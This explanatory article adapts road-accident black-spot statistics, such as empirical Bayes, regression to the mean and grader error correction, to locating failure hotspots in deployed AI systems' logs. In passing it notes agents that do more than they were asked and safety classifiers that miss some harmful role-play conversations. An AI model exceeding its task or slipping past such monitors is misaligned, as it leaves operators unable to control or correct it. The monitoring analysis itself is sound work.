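# Finding concentrated failures in deployed AI systems with accident black-spot statistics

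## Black spots, failure logs and regression to the mean

A black spot is a place on a road network, usually a junction, bend or short stretch, that has more accidents than similar places. Road authorities look for black spots so they can spend limited repair money on the worst few. But accidents are rare at any single place, and luck has a lot to do with them. A list of the junctions with the most accidents last year will include both dangerous junctions and unlucky ones, with no obvious way to tell them apart. Over about half a century, traffic engineers have developed a statistical procedure for separating the two and for checking whether a repair worked.

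Companies that run AI systems end up with a similar list. A customer service chatbot or an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) produces logs, and some of the logged work went wrong. The failures may concentrate around one kind of request, one group of users or one setting. If such a cluster is real, it is a hotspot, the AI counterpart of a black spot. Road engineers built their procedure to determine whether a cluster is real and whether a fix removed it.

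### What makes a place a black spot

Official definitions of a black spot differ widely. Elvik (2007), in *State-of-the-art approaches to road accident black spot management and safety analysis*, compared the rules of eight European countries. Norway's rule was the simplest. It counted any location up to 100 metres long with at least four injury accidents in the last five years. The rule didn't adjust for traffic volume, so a junction could qualify just by being busy. Danish engineers instead compared each site with the normal count for its type. If roundabouts of some type normally have 2.8 accidents in five years, one that recorded five would not qualify in Denmark, because an ordinary roundabout of that type has five or more in about 15% of five-year periods.

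Elvik defines a black spot as a location that has a higher expected number of accidents than other similar locations because of local risk factors.

The expected count is the average number of accidents a site would have over the long run if conditions stayed the same. Nobody can observe it, but the police register the recorded count, which differs from it by chance. "Similar" sites are alike in the things engineers already know to matter, such as traffic volume, speed limit and number of lanes. The last part of the definition requires that something specific to the site, such as a hedge that hides oncoming cars, explains the difference.

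In one of Elvik's worked examples, a site recorded 15 accidents. A baseline model, a regression that predicts the normal count for a site from its exposure and traits, gave 6.45 for such a site. The empirical Bayes (EB) estimate, a weighted average of those two numbers, was 12.29. So 43% of the recorded accidents are attributable to general factors that similar sites share, 18% to chance, and the remaining 39%, a little under six accidents, to the site itself. That 39% also includes the effect of any general factor that the model's builders failed to measure.

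### What an AI failure log holds

Austrian police have to fill out a standard form for every injury accident on a public road. AI operators usually have only a record of everything the system did, with successes and failures mixed together. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes software for analysing such records from agents. Its basic unit is one complete run, stored as a sequence of messages, calls to software tools and the results of those calls. Often nothing in the record marks a run as a failure. Dar's examples of failures include bugs that never raise an error and agents that do more than they were asked to do. A grader (a classifier or language model that labels logged outputs) or a human reader therefore has to decide which runs failed before anyone can count the failures.

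Incident reports are a different kind of log, in which the failures are already identified. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) draws on 150 of them, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies' production systems. Two researchers coded each report for where the failure began, how it spread, how people detected it and how long that took, and its root cause. This gives much more detail than a count, but the sample is selected, because a report was included only if it had a documented cause and the failure either reached users or alerted the on-call engineer.

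One public collection, the AI Incident Database, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, largely from press coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count from such a source depends on how often each use causes harm, how much use there is, and how readily people report harm. If reports double, any of the three may have changed.

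Road engineers call the amount of use exposure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reports that AI operators and registries rarely record it, so their counts can't be read as failure rates. The paper recommends logs that link each task to the system version, the exposure, the tools used, the severity of any failure and the corrective action that followed. With such a log, the road terms apply to AI systems roughly as follows.

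| Term | On roads | In AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A junction or a fixed section of road | A defined category of use, such as refund requests in Spanish |
| Recorded count | Accidents the police registered there in a period | Outputs in that category that a grader labelled as failures |
| Exposure | Vehicles or vehicle-kilometres | Conversations, task-hours or tool calls |
| Repair | New signals, lighting or a straighter bend | Retraining, a changed prompt or policy, tighter permissions |

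The analogy is weakest in the first and last rows. A junction exists whether or not anyone studies it, but a category of AI use is defined by an analyst, and another analyst could define it differently. The analogy is weaker still for repairs, because new traffic lights at one junction leave the rest of the network physically unchanged, while retraining a model changes its behavior everywhere at once, including at the sites an engineer would have liked to keep for comparison. AI operators do have one advantage over road engineers, which is that they can replay last month's inputs through the system.

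### Identical sites, different counts

Suppose an operator sorts a chatbot's traffic into 100 categories that are, unknown to anyone, exactly equally good. Each has an expected count of two failures a month. If failures strike independently and at a steady rate, the recorded count follows the Poisson distribution, under which a site with expected count $\lambda$ records exactly $k$ failures with probability

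$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

With $\lambda = 2$ for every category, about 14 categories will record no failures in a given month, 27 will record one, 27 two, 18 three, 9 four, and 5 will record five or more. Anyone looking at the dashboard will see five terrible categories and fourteen perfect ones, and will probably come up with a theory to explain the difference.

Suppose the operator rewrites the instructions for the five worst categories, and the rewrite has no effect. Those categories averaged 5.4 failures in the month used to select them. Next month they will average about two, like all the others, and the rewrite will seem to have removed more than 60% of the failures.

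If failure counts at identical sites follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean. Variance beyond what chance and the baseline model explain is called overdispersion, and it suggests that the sites really differ. This evidence is weaker for AI systems because their failures are often not independent. One broken tool can spoil a hundred runs in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues fitted trends to monthly counts of disengagements, occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, with mileage as exposure. The variance around the trend was close to the Poisson value for Cruise (1.09 times) and Zoox (1.12 times), but higher for Waymo (2.03 times) and Pony AI (2.99 times). Once they allowed for the extra variance, a slight apparent improvement at Waymo was no longer distinguishable from no change.

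### Regression to the mean

The useless rewrite is an example of regression to the mean. Sites picked for a high recorded count tend to have a lower count next time, even without repair. This also happens on real roads, even though their sites do differ from one another. *Illustrating Regression to the Mean*, an appendix to the Transportation Research Board's *Evaluation of the Use and Effectiveness of Wildlife Crossings* (2008), gives crash counts for nearly 13,000 California road segments over two successive three-year periods.

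| Crashes on the segment, 1997–1999 | Number of segments | Total crashes, 1997–1999 | Total crashes, 2000–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,941 | 0 | 951 | Up from zero |
| 1 | 792 | 792 | 343 | −56.7% |
| 2 | 147 | 294 | 149 | −49.3% |
| 3 | 55 | 165 | 84 | −49.1% |
| 4 | 21 | 84 | 41 | −51.2% |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 27 | −32.5% |
| 6 or more | 8 | 61 | 41 | −32.8% |

Segments with at least one crash in the first period went from 1,436 crashes to 685, a fall of 52%. Repairs are unlikely to explain this. Some California segments may have had work done, since the appendix describes only its Utah segments as largely unaltered. But the 792 segments with a single crash fell furthest, and a highway agency is unlikely to have rebuilt hundreds of roads over one crash each in three years. The roads weren't getting safer in general either, since the total across all segments rose from 1,436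 to 1,636. The rise came from the 11,941 segments that had no crashes in the first period by chance, even though their expected count was above zero.

Recorded counts still help identify the more dangerous segments. Segments with four crashes in the first period averaged 1.95 in the second, those with two averaged 1.01, and those with none averaged 0.08. Crashes fell by about half on the segments that had recorded two or four, but those with four still averaged more than twenty times as many in the second period as those with none.

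How far the counts fall depends on how much of the spread between sites is luck, and the data in the same appendix allow a rough check. In California, the mean was 0.11 crashes per segment in three years and the variance was about 0.21, so Poisson luck accounted for about half of the spread. Counts on the segments with crashes also fell by about half. Utah's 3,699 one-mile segments had a mean of 0.84 and a variance of at least 6.5, so luck accounted for no more than about an eighth of the spread. Counts on the segments with crashes fell by only 14% there.

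An AI log with a few broad categories and hundreds of failures in each will be at least as reliable as Utah's data. If an operator divides traffic into thousands of narrow categories, or counts only rare and severe failures, most categories will have zero or one failure and the worst-looking ones will be mostly noise, as in California. This tradeoff is uncomfortable because the narrow categories are the ones engineers can act on.

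### The procedure, and whether anyone has run it on AI

Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the 1870s, in work on heredity. In 1980 Ezra Hauer showed that when road sites are chosen for their bad record, repairs look more effective than they are. Hauer called this error bias by selection and later developed the empirical Bayes (EB) approach to correct it. Elvik found that by 2007 EB was widely used in North America, but that of the eight European countries only Portugal had adopted it for black spots, and only partly.

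Applied to AI, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Divide the system's use into sites, without drawing the boundaries around known failures.
2. Count the failures at each site.
3. Measure each site's exposure.
4. Estimate each site's expected count, from its own record and a baseline model.
5. Rank the sites and choose a threshold for calling one a hotspot.
6. Look for a cause at each candidate, and discard those that chance explains.
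7. Repair, and compare the result with what would have happened anyway.

Step 6 does not have to find a contributing factor. In the conventional road version, if analysts still find none after a second look, they class the black spot as false and make no changes to the site.

No published study appears to have run all seven steps on a log of AI failures. The most progress has been on estimation. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, took 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, treated them as the traffic of one deployed service, and split them into 63 domains by model and type of conversation. They estimated each domain's average from a tenth of the ratings, pulling the noisier domains towards a regression prediction, which is almost the same method road engineers use. Their typical error was about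 1.5 points, against 2.5 for plain domain averages. In a separate test on benchmark questions, however, pulling every domain towards a common average barely helped, and most of the gain came from extra information about the questions. This suggests that an AI operator will need a decent baseline model before EB is worth using. The study estimated average satisfaction rather than failures, and it did not screen for hotspots or repair anything.

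Earlier work applied similar methods to test sets. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate language models' accuracy by topic, and cut the mean squared error by 30% on average compared with raw topic averages. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) produces usable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Both use evaluation data, for which someone has already decided the right answers.

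Studies of real conversations tend not to correct for regression to the mean. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), people checked 800 exchanges from 2023 for hallucinations, meaning output that is false or inconsistent with the request or the conversation. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of all exchanges and in 60.0% of those about maths and numbers, the worst topic. The sample came from 24 topic clusters, an average of about 33 exchanges each. If the maths topic was about that size, chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap, so maths was probably a weak point for those models. But 60% is the highest of many noisy rates, so the long-run rate for maths was more likely below it than above.

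Dar's Taxi does something close to the first step at scale by sorting millions of agent steps into clusters, and engineers can write checks that catch an old bug if it returns. It has no baseline model or expected counts, so a cluster with many failures may simply have a lot of traffic. Pan and colleagues do account for exposure in their analysis of self-driving cars, and Abraham and colleagues divide incident counts by the miles that autonomous cars drove in California. However, Pan and colleagues compare manufacturers, and Abraham and colleagues compare months. Neither team breaks the driving down by junction, weather or time of day, which a search for hotspots would have to do first.

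## Dividing AI use into sites that can be counted

A road authority can list every three-legged junction in its district before anyone looks at the accident records. Elvik requires black spots to come from a known population of sites like this, which someone could in principle count one by one. The list includes junctions with no accidents, and without them nobody can work out how many accidents are normal. It also sets each site's boundaries before the accident data can influence them.

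An AI log has no junctions to serve as ready-made sites, so someone has to draw the boundaries. Reading the failures first and drawing boundaries around them is tempting but causes problems. There is decent evidence of these problems because road engineers have long done much the same thing.

### The sliding window

A sliding window is a frame of fixed length that an engineer moves along a road until it contains more accidents than it would if moved slightly in either direction. The stretch of road inside the frame becomes the site. In Elvik's survey of eight European countries, Austria used a 250-metre window, Flanders used a 100-metre one, and Norway and Hungary each used two lengths, 100 and 1,000 metres. Germany looked for clusters on accident maps, which is nearly the same method, so Switzerland was the only country that used nothing like a sliding window.

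In 1990 Hauer and Quaye used a constructed population to calculate how much chance distorts the selection of high-risk road sections. The population had 900 sections with an expected count of one accident, 90 with two and 10 with three. They assumed that recorded counts followed a Poisson distribution and flagged every section with five or more recorded accidents. Elvik reports their result alongside two comparisons on real roads and a simulation.

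| Population | Accidents needed to flag a site | Flagged with fixed sections | Flagged with a sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and Quaye's 1,000 constructed sections | 5 | 10 | 34 |
| 100 real sections of 1 km, four years | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 real sections of 4 km, one year | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| Elvik's 1,000 simulated sites, 50 of them true black spots | 4 | 66 (28 true) | 113 (42 true) |

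Some fixed sections are still flagged by chance. By the Poisson formula, about three of the ten fixed sections flagged in the first row have an expected count of only one. But with the sliding window, the great majority of the 34 flagged sections are safer than average. The inflation was milder on real roads. The window also made the worst places look worse. Its top 1-kilometre section had 14 accidents, compared with 11 in the top fixed section.

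In the last row, the window caught 42 of the 50 true black spots and the fixed sections only 28, so an engineer with unlimited time to investigate might prefer the window. But a later step compares each count with the baseline model's prediction for an ordinary section. Because the window is placed where its count is highest, its excess over that prediction will be too large even where nothing is wrong.

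There is reason to expect more inflation in AI logs than on roads, because a window on a road can only move along a line, while an analyst grouping conversations can shift the boundary by topic, wording, length, language, tool, time of day or any mixture of these. A category with an expected count of two failures has about a 5% chance of recording five or more. If the analyst could choose among ten boundaries whose counts were independent, the chance that at least one reached five would be 42%. Real alternatives overlap, which lowers this figure, but there are far more than ten of them, which raises it. No published study appears to have measured this inflation on an AI log, so its size is a guess.

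### Lists drawn up in advance

The simplest AI sites come from fields already in the log, such as the language of the request, the tool an agent called or the customer account. These fields take little work to use, and nobody chose them with the failures in mind. But combining them quickly increases the number of sites. Twenty topics, ten languages and five tools make 1,000 combinations, many with almost no records.

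Topics need more work, because someone has to write the list and a classifier has to assign each conversation to an entry. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether failures cluster in categories that people had labelled beforehand. One of their datasets has 4,900 school maths problems, each mapped to one of 49 curriculum standards. They flagged a standard if the model got at least one problem wrong for every two it got right. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they flagged five standards, which contained 37.6% of all its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, they flagged only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

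Both models are old now, but the comparison shows that a fixed list can match one model's failures well and the next one's badly. Stringham and colleagues point out that failures may be concentrated even when no category in the list looks bad, because the list may have no label for the groups where they occur.

Clustering can supply a list of sites where no taxonomy exists. The best-documented example is Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model first extracts a short statement from each conversation, such as what the user asked for. A second model converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and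 recalculating the centres until they stop changing. Finally, a model titles each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The analyst rightly waits until after this step to colour the clusters by some rate, such as the share of conversations in which the model refused. Anthropic's staff used this method to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. They compared each cluster's flag rate with a separate score from Claude for how concerning the conversations were. The two measures broadly agreed across clusters (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements showed where the classifiers went wrong. For example, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, but often flagged the combat statistics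 of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics in the right broad category. Real conversations are messier, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that the method handles rare topics and mixed conversations poorly. Several clusters may also describe the same behaviour, which would split a hotspot's failures among them, and none may stand out.

Clusters can also change when an operator reruns k-means. With monthly runs, a "refunds" cluster in May may not cover the same requests as the one in June. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions ran studies through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. For one of them, the evaluation group METR, Anthropic drew about 250,000 coding conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage. Comparing failure counts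 this way requires the same clusters for both periods. The operator can cluster both periods together, or keep the old cluster centres fixed and assign each new conversation to the nearest one.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Machine learning researchers have put more effort into a different approach, slice discovery. A slice is a group of inputs that share some characteristic. Slice discovery methods search for slices on which the model makes unusually many errors and which are coherent, meaning a person could say what the members have in common. A standard example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model had learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so it often missed patients without a drain, who were still in danger.

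Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, introduced a widely used method with three steps.

1. Embed. A model trained on pairs of inputs and texts turns each image into an embedding $z_i$, placed near the embeddings of phrases that describe it.
2. Slice. A statistical model assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices $S_j$. Each slice has its own typical region of the embedding space, its own mix of true labels $y$ and its own mix of model predictions $\hat{y}$. The algorithm looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

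$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

3. Describe. The algorithm averages the embeddings in a slice, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a long list of candidates.

The exponent $\gamma$ matters most here. When it is zero, the labels and predictions drop out of the formula, and the method clusters examples by content alone. As $\gamma$ rises, examples with the same kind of error are more likely to end up together, even if their contents are less alike. This is like letting the window on a road slide further towards the accidents.

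To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice, for instance because they had made one kind of image rare in the training data. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, an improvement of 12 percentage points over earlier methods on a hard test. But an operator can't use this result to estimate how many of the slices Domino reports in everyday use are genuine, because every setting in the test contained a weak slice.

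Later methods give more weight to the model's errors. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, fix the maximum size of the slice and then choose the examples with the highest total loss (a measure of how wrong the model was), plus a bonus if the examples lie close together. This closely matches a sliding window. The method worked better than Domino on the Domino benchmark. For weak slices made from rare images, 61% of its ten highest-ranked examples belonged to the slice, against 52.5% for Domino. A variant in Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, keeps subdividing the data until it finds slices that are large enough and have accuracy below a set threshold.

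*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new test questions for a language model, focusing on areas where the model has already failed. It then clusters only the failures, using both the question and a description of the error. It does compare failures at the edge of a cluster with similar questions the model got right, which helps to show where the weakness stops. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it can't produce a recorded count, because the number of questions of each kind depends on the search. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the questions generated from one general-knowledge benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%, but these figures are not estimates of how often the models fail for their users.

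### What happens when people check the slices

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in photographs and picked five kinds: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of photographs in which the model tended to miss the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more slices by drawing misclassified photographs at random.

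Fifteen computer science students then looked at 12 slices each, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about what kind of photograph the model had trouble with, giving 180 hypotheses in total. All three students who saw one of the slices wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". The researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses. For each test, they collected other photographs that fitted the description, whether or not the model had failed on them, and measured the model's accuracy. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that kind of object.

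| Source of the slice | Hypotheses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Domino was the only method with a statistically significant advantage over random errors. Still, about a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino and half of those from PlaneSpot described groups on which the model did little or no worse than usual.

People could not spot incorrect descriptions by looking at the images, because the number of images in a slice that fitted a student's description was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Where at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from the two methods. All three students agreed on what a slice showed in only a quarter of cases.

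Johnson and colleagues explain why a slice can look convincing and still be wrong. The methods search for high error, so they may select the failures from an ordinary group and leave out the successes. Suppose a model misses the skis in 30% of all photographs and in 30% of photographs taken on a chairlift. A method that groups twenty of the missed chairlift photographs produces a coherent slice with 100% error, even though chairlift photographs are not a hotspot.

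As with the sliding window, the boundary was drawn around the failures, so the count inside it is not a fair sample of the site. Some of the wrong hypotheses surely came from students misdescribing a real weakness, and the study can't separate this cause from the choice of boundary. The remedy for both is to count again on data that wasn't used to draw the boundary.

### Keeping failures out of the boundary

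An operator can avoid the problem by clustering without failure labels. Leaving out the grader's verdict is not enough, because if the model clusters whole conversations, the AI's apologies and users' complaints may lead it to group failed ones together. Clustering only on the user's opening request is safer. A hand-written taxonomy can have the same problem. An analyst who reads forty complaints about refunds in Spanish and then adds "refunds in Spanish" to the list has fitted the category to the failures, as a sliding window does.

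The alternative is to let a method search for bad slices in one half of the log and count failures in the other. If failures at a site follow a Poisson distribution with expected count $\lambda$, and a coin toss assigns each one to half A or half B, then the counts in the two halves are independent, each with an expected count of $\lambda/2$. Chance highs or lows in half A therefore don't bias the count in half B, however extensively the method searches half A.

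Two practical points decide whether the independence holds:

- The membership rule must depend on the input only. Domino's rule takes the true label as well, so an operator who used it unchanged might still be sorting examples partly by how they turned out. Johnson and colleagues got around this by using the written description as the rule and collecting everything that matched it.
- The halves must not share an incident. A coin toss would divide the runs that a single broken tool spoiled about equally between the halves, and the false hotspot would pass the check. Splitting by day or by customer keeps such a burst on one side.

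Searching half the log for sites and counting failures in the other half leaves only half the data for the count, which matters most at sites with few failures. A running service can reduce this loss by searching last month's log and counting in this month's, provided that the model and its instructions stayed the same. Clustering without labels leaves the whole log for counting, but it can miss a hotspot that cuts across topics, such as every request containing a date in an unusual format. Slice discovery is more likely to find such hotspots, and running it on half the log is a good way to get candidates.

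Whichever route the operator takes, a slice that survives still needs a baseline prediction before anyone can say that its count is high.

### Users as sites

Failures might also cluster around particular people. Safety researchers studied this idea for decades in factories and on roads, calling it accident proneness. In 1919 the British statisticians Major Greenwood and Hilda Woods studied accidents among women in munitions factories. A few workers had several accidents each, and a model in which workers differed in their liability to accidents fitted the records better than one based on pure chance. The following year, Greenwood and Udny Yule derived the resulting distribution, the negative binomial, which road engineers now use to describe differences between sites.

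By the mid-1920s psychologists were treating accident proneness as a personal trait, and it seemed that an employer or a licensing office could prevent many accidents by removing a few people. The evidence never really supported this. In 1951 Arbous and Kerrich published a critique showing that the same distribution of accidents can arise without any such trait, if some people do more dangerous work or if one accident makes another more likely.

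Chance alone can make some users look prone to failure. Elvik's simulated population includes a group of 650 identical sites, each with an expected count of 0.2, and the same arithmetic applies to 650 identical users. In a typical period, 532 of them have no failures, 106 have one, 11 have two and one has three. The 12 users with more than one failure are under 2% of the total but account for 19% of all failures.

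Counting failures by user makes the exposure problem severe, because one person may send a thousand requests in a month and another only three. A user's failures also depend on what that user asks for, so "difficult users" may be people who work in a difficult category. Sorting failures by type of request first would show this. Any remaining differences between users could still be worth knowing, for instance if a speech system consistently fails people with a certain accent.

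Treating individual users as sites also puts their privacy at risk. In ordinary use, Clio protects privacy by discarding any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, which would rule out a site consisting of one user. Anthropic drops this rule for safety investigations, where staff can trace results to individual accounts, but it restricts access to a small number of authorised people. Larger groups reduce the risk but don't remove it. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that private details can leak even from summaries of whole clusters. For most failure analysis, broad groups such as new accounts or speakers of one language are better sites than individual users.

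### How large a site should be

Counts at narrow sites are as noisy as those for the California road segments, but a broad site may hide a concentrated failure. Suppose a model normally fails in 2% of conversations, but fails in 20% of one group of 50 conversations. That group should produce 10 failures instead of one, and the nine extra failures are easy to miss in the total for a much larger site.

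If that group sits inside a category of 10,000 conversations, the category's expected count rises from 200 to 209. Chance alone typically moves a count of 200 up or down by about 14, so nobody will notice the increase. In a category of 1,000, the expected count rises from 20 to 29. That increase is about twice the usual chance variation, so it might attract attention. If the operator divides all 10,000 conversations into 200 sites of 50, the bad group stands out, with 10 failures where the other sites average one.

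But narrow sites work this well only because the example is extreme. Among 200 sites with an expected count of one failure, about four will record four or more by chance. A milder hotspot, with a failure rate of 6% and an expected count of three, reaches four failures only about 35% of the time. It would usually go unflagged, and when it was flagged, it would be listed alongside about four sites whose failure rates are normal.

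Stringham and colleagues use two measures that help with this choice. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group, and the error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. A group called "complex problem solving" might have high coverage but an error ratio too low to be useful, since the model also gets many of those problems right. They recommend setting thresholds for both measures with the people who will use the results, because one error for every three correct answers may be tolerable in some settings but alarming in medicine.

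Road engineers can also get more accidents per site by counting over a longer period, though Elvik sees little point in going beyond five years. An AI operator may have less than five months before a new model changes the expected counts, so it often has to use larger sites instead.

Norway dealt with this by screening at two sizes, adding a threshold of ten accidents in a kilometre to its rule for 100-metre spots. An operator could do the same with a hierarchy like Clio's by counting failures in both the broad categories and the narrow clusters beneath them. The operator should fix the levels before anyone sees the failures, because moving up and down the hierarchy until something looks bad has the same problem as sliding a window along a road. Some failures are too rare to form a hotspot at any level, so a single disastrous conversation should be investigated on its own.

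## Counting failures in incident logs

Once an operator has defined its sites, it needs a recorded count of failures for each one. The count can come from user ratings, support tickets, investigated and confirmed incidents, or a grader run over a sample of the traffic. All four miss failures, and in practice they miss a far larger share at some sites than at others. As a result, the worst sites may not have the highest recorded counts, as they would if the same share were missed at every site.

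### What reaches the operator

Few users rate anything, and those who do aren't typical. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 people had about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. If those ratings were spread evenly over 100 sites, each site would have about two. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose feedback implied a quality of 34% when the corrected figure was 83%. The selection bias there differed more than 28-fold between types of interaction, which would hide almost any real hotspot.

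Many users don't complain in the conversation when an AI system fails. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model grade 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. This is partly because most of the conversations had only one request, so they contain no later message in which the user could object. Among longer conversations with failures, 50% had no overt sign.

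Filing a support ticket takes more effort than a click, so tickets over-represent failures that stop people working. Companies rarely publish their tickets, but public issue trackers are a rough substitute. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 5,302 issues that users had filed about three families of open models. After removing how-to questions, feature requests, duplicates and anything they couldn't confirm, they had 705 failures, of which 61% were crashes. People who run models on their own machines do get a lot of crashes, but they are also more likely to ask for help with a crash than with a plausible wrong answer.

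Confirmed incidents are the most trustworthy records but also the scarcest. They leave out failures that nobody noticed or could explain. Public incident databases also don't record how much each system was used, so they can't provide failure rates on their own.

### Uneven reporting

Road engineers have the same problem with police records. The Australian Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics' *Evaluation of the Black Spot Program* (1995) describes Hauer and Hakkert's review of 18 studies. They estimated that official statistics were accurate to within about 5% for deaths, but missed some 20% of injuries that needed hospital treatment and about half of all injuries.

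Police records also miss some road users more often than others. In Western Australia, researchers matched hospital patients to police records and found 79% of injured motor vehicle drivers, but only 29% of motorcyclists who had crashed alone. At those rates, police data would include about three of ten motorcyclists hospitalised after crashing alone at a bend, but about eight of ten drivers hospitalised after crashing at a junction. Scaling up every count by an average ratio wouldn't help, because such ratios have no known validity at a single site, so the Bureau made no adjustment.

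Chatbot users also differ in how often their failures are visible. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. The most fluent users, who took on harder tasks, had a failure in 64% of their conversations, against 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible in what they wrote, against 12% for the least fluent. An operator that counted only visible failures would find them in about 38% of the most fluent users' conversations and 3% of the least fluent users', a difference of about thirteenfold when the real one is less than threefold.

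### How a grader can create a hotspot

Grading a random sample of traffic can reveal failures that nobody complains about. Pinterest has done this daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

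But graders make mistakes of their own. A grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of good outputs that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the flagged rate $q$ is

$$q = Se\,\theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

The first term is the number of failures the grader catches, and the second is the number of false alarms. Suppose two sites each have 100,000 outputs and a true failure rate of 0.1%. The grader catches 90% of failures at both, but its specificity is 99% at site A and 98% at site B, perhaps because B's requests are in a language the grader handles less well.

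| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 100 |
| Real failures flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Good outputs flagged | 999 | 1,998 |
| Flagged rate | 1.09% | 2.09% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 92% | 96% |

Site B looks almost twice as bad as site A, but the whole difference is grader error. More data would only make the false hotspot more convincing. Chance typically moves a count of 1,089 by about 33, so a gap of 999 will be statistically significant on any test. An EB estimate won't remove the gap, because EB corrects for chance and the grader is wrong in the same way every time.

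There is some evidence that graders behave this way. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with prompts that applied different amounts of pressure. An automatic grader flagged answers that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, a common summary of how well flags match real cases, was 0.916, which most people would accept, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 answers per prompt, that spread could be due to chance.

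A second test, on 300 matched cases, gives firmer evidence. One kind of pressure raised unsupported claims over a neutral prompt by 9.3 percentage points according to the grader, but by 2.3 points, indistinguishable from zero, according to the reference rater. The reference rater was also a language model, so the test measures disagreement between two graders, and no human checked either one.

Sensitivity can also fall sharply. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used generated test conversations to study a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automatic gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the gate ignored those scores anyway.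 Most of the missed defects involved several turns, such as a wrong item left in the cart, so a site with long conversations could appear to have few defects simply because the gate missed them.

### Correcting the count by hand

If people label a sample of a site's outputs, the operator can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity there and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

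This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. For site B, it gives (0.0209 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 0.1%, so the site no longer counts as a hotspot.

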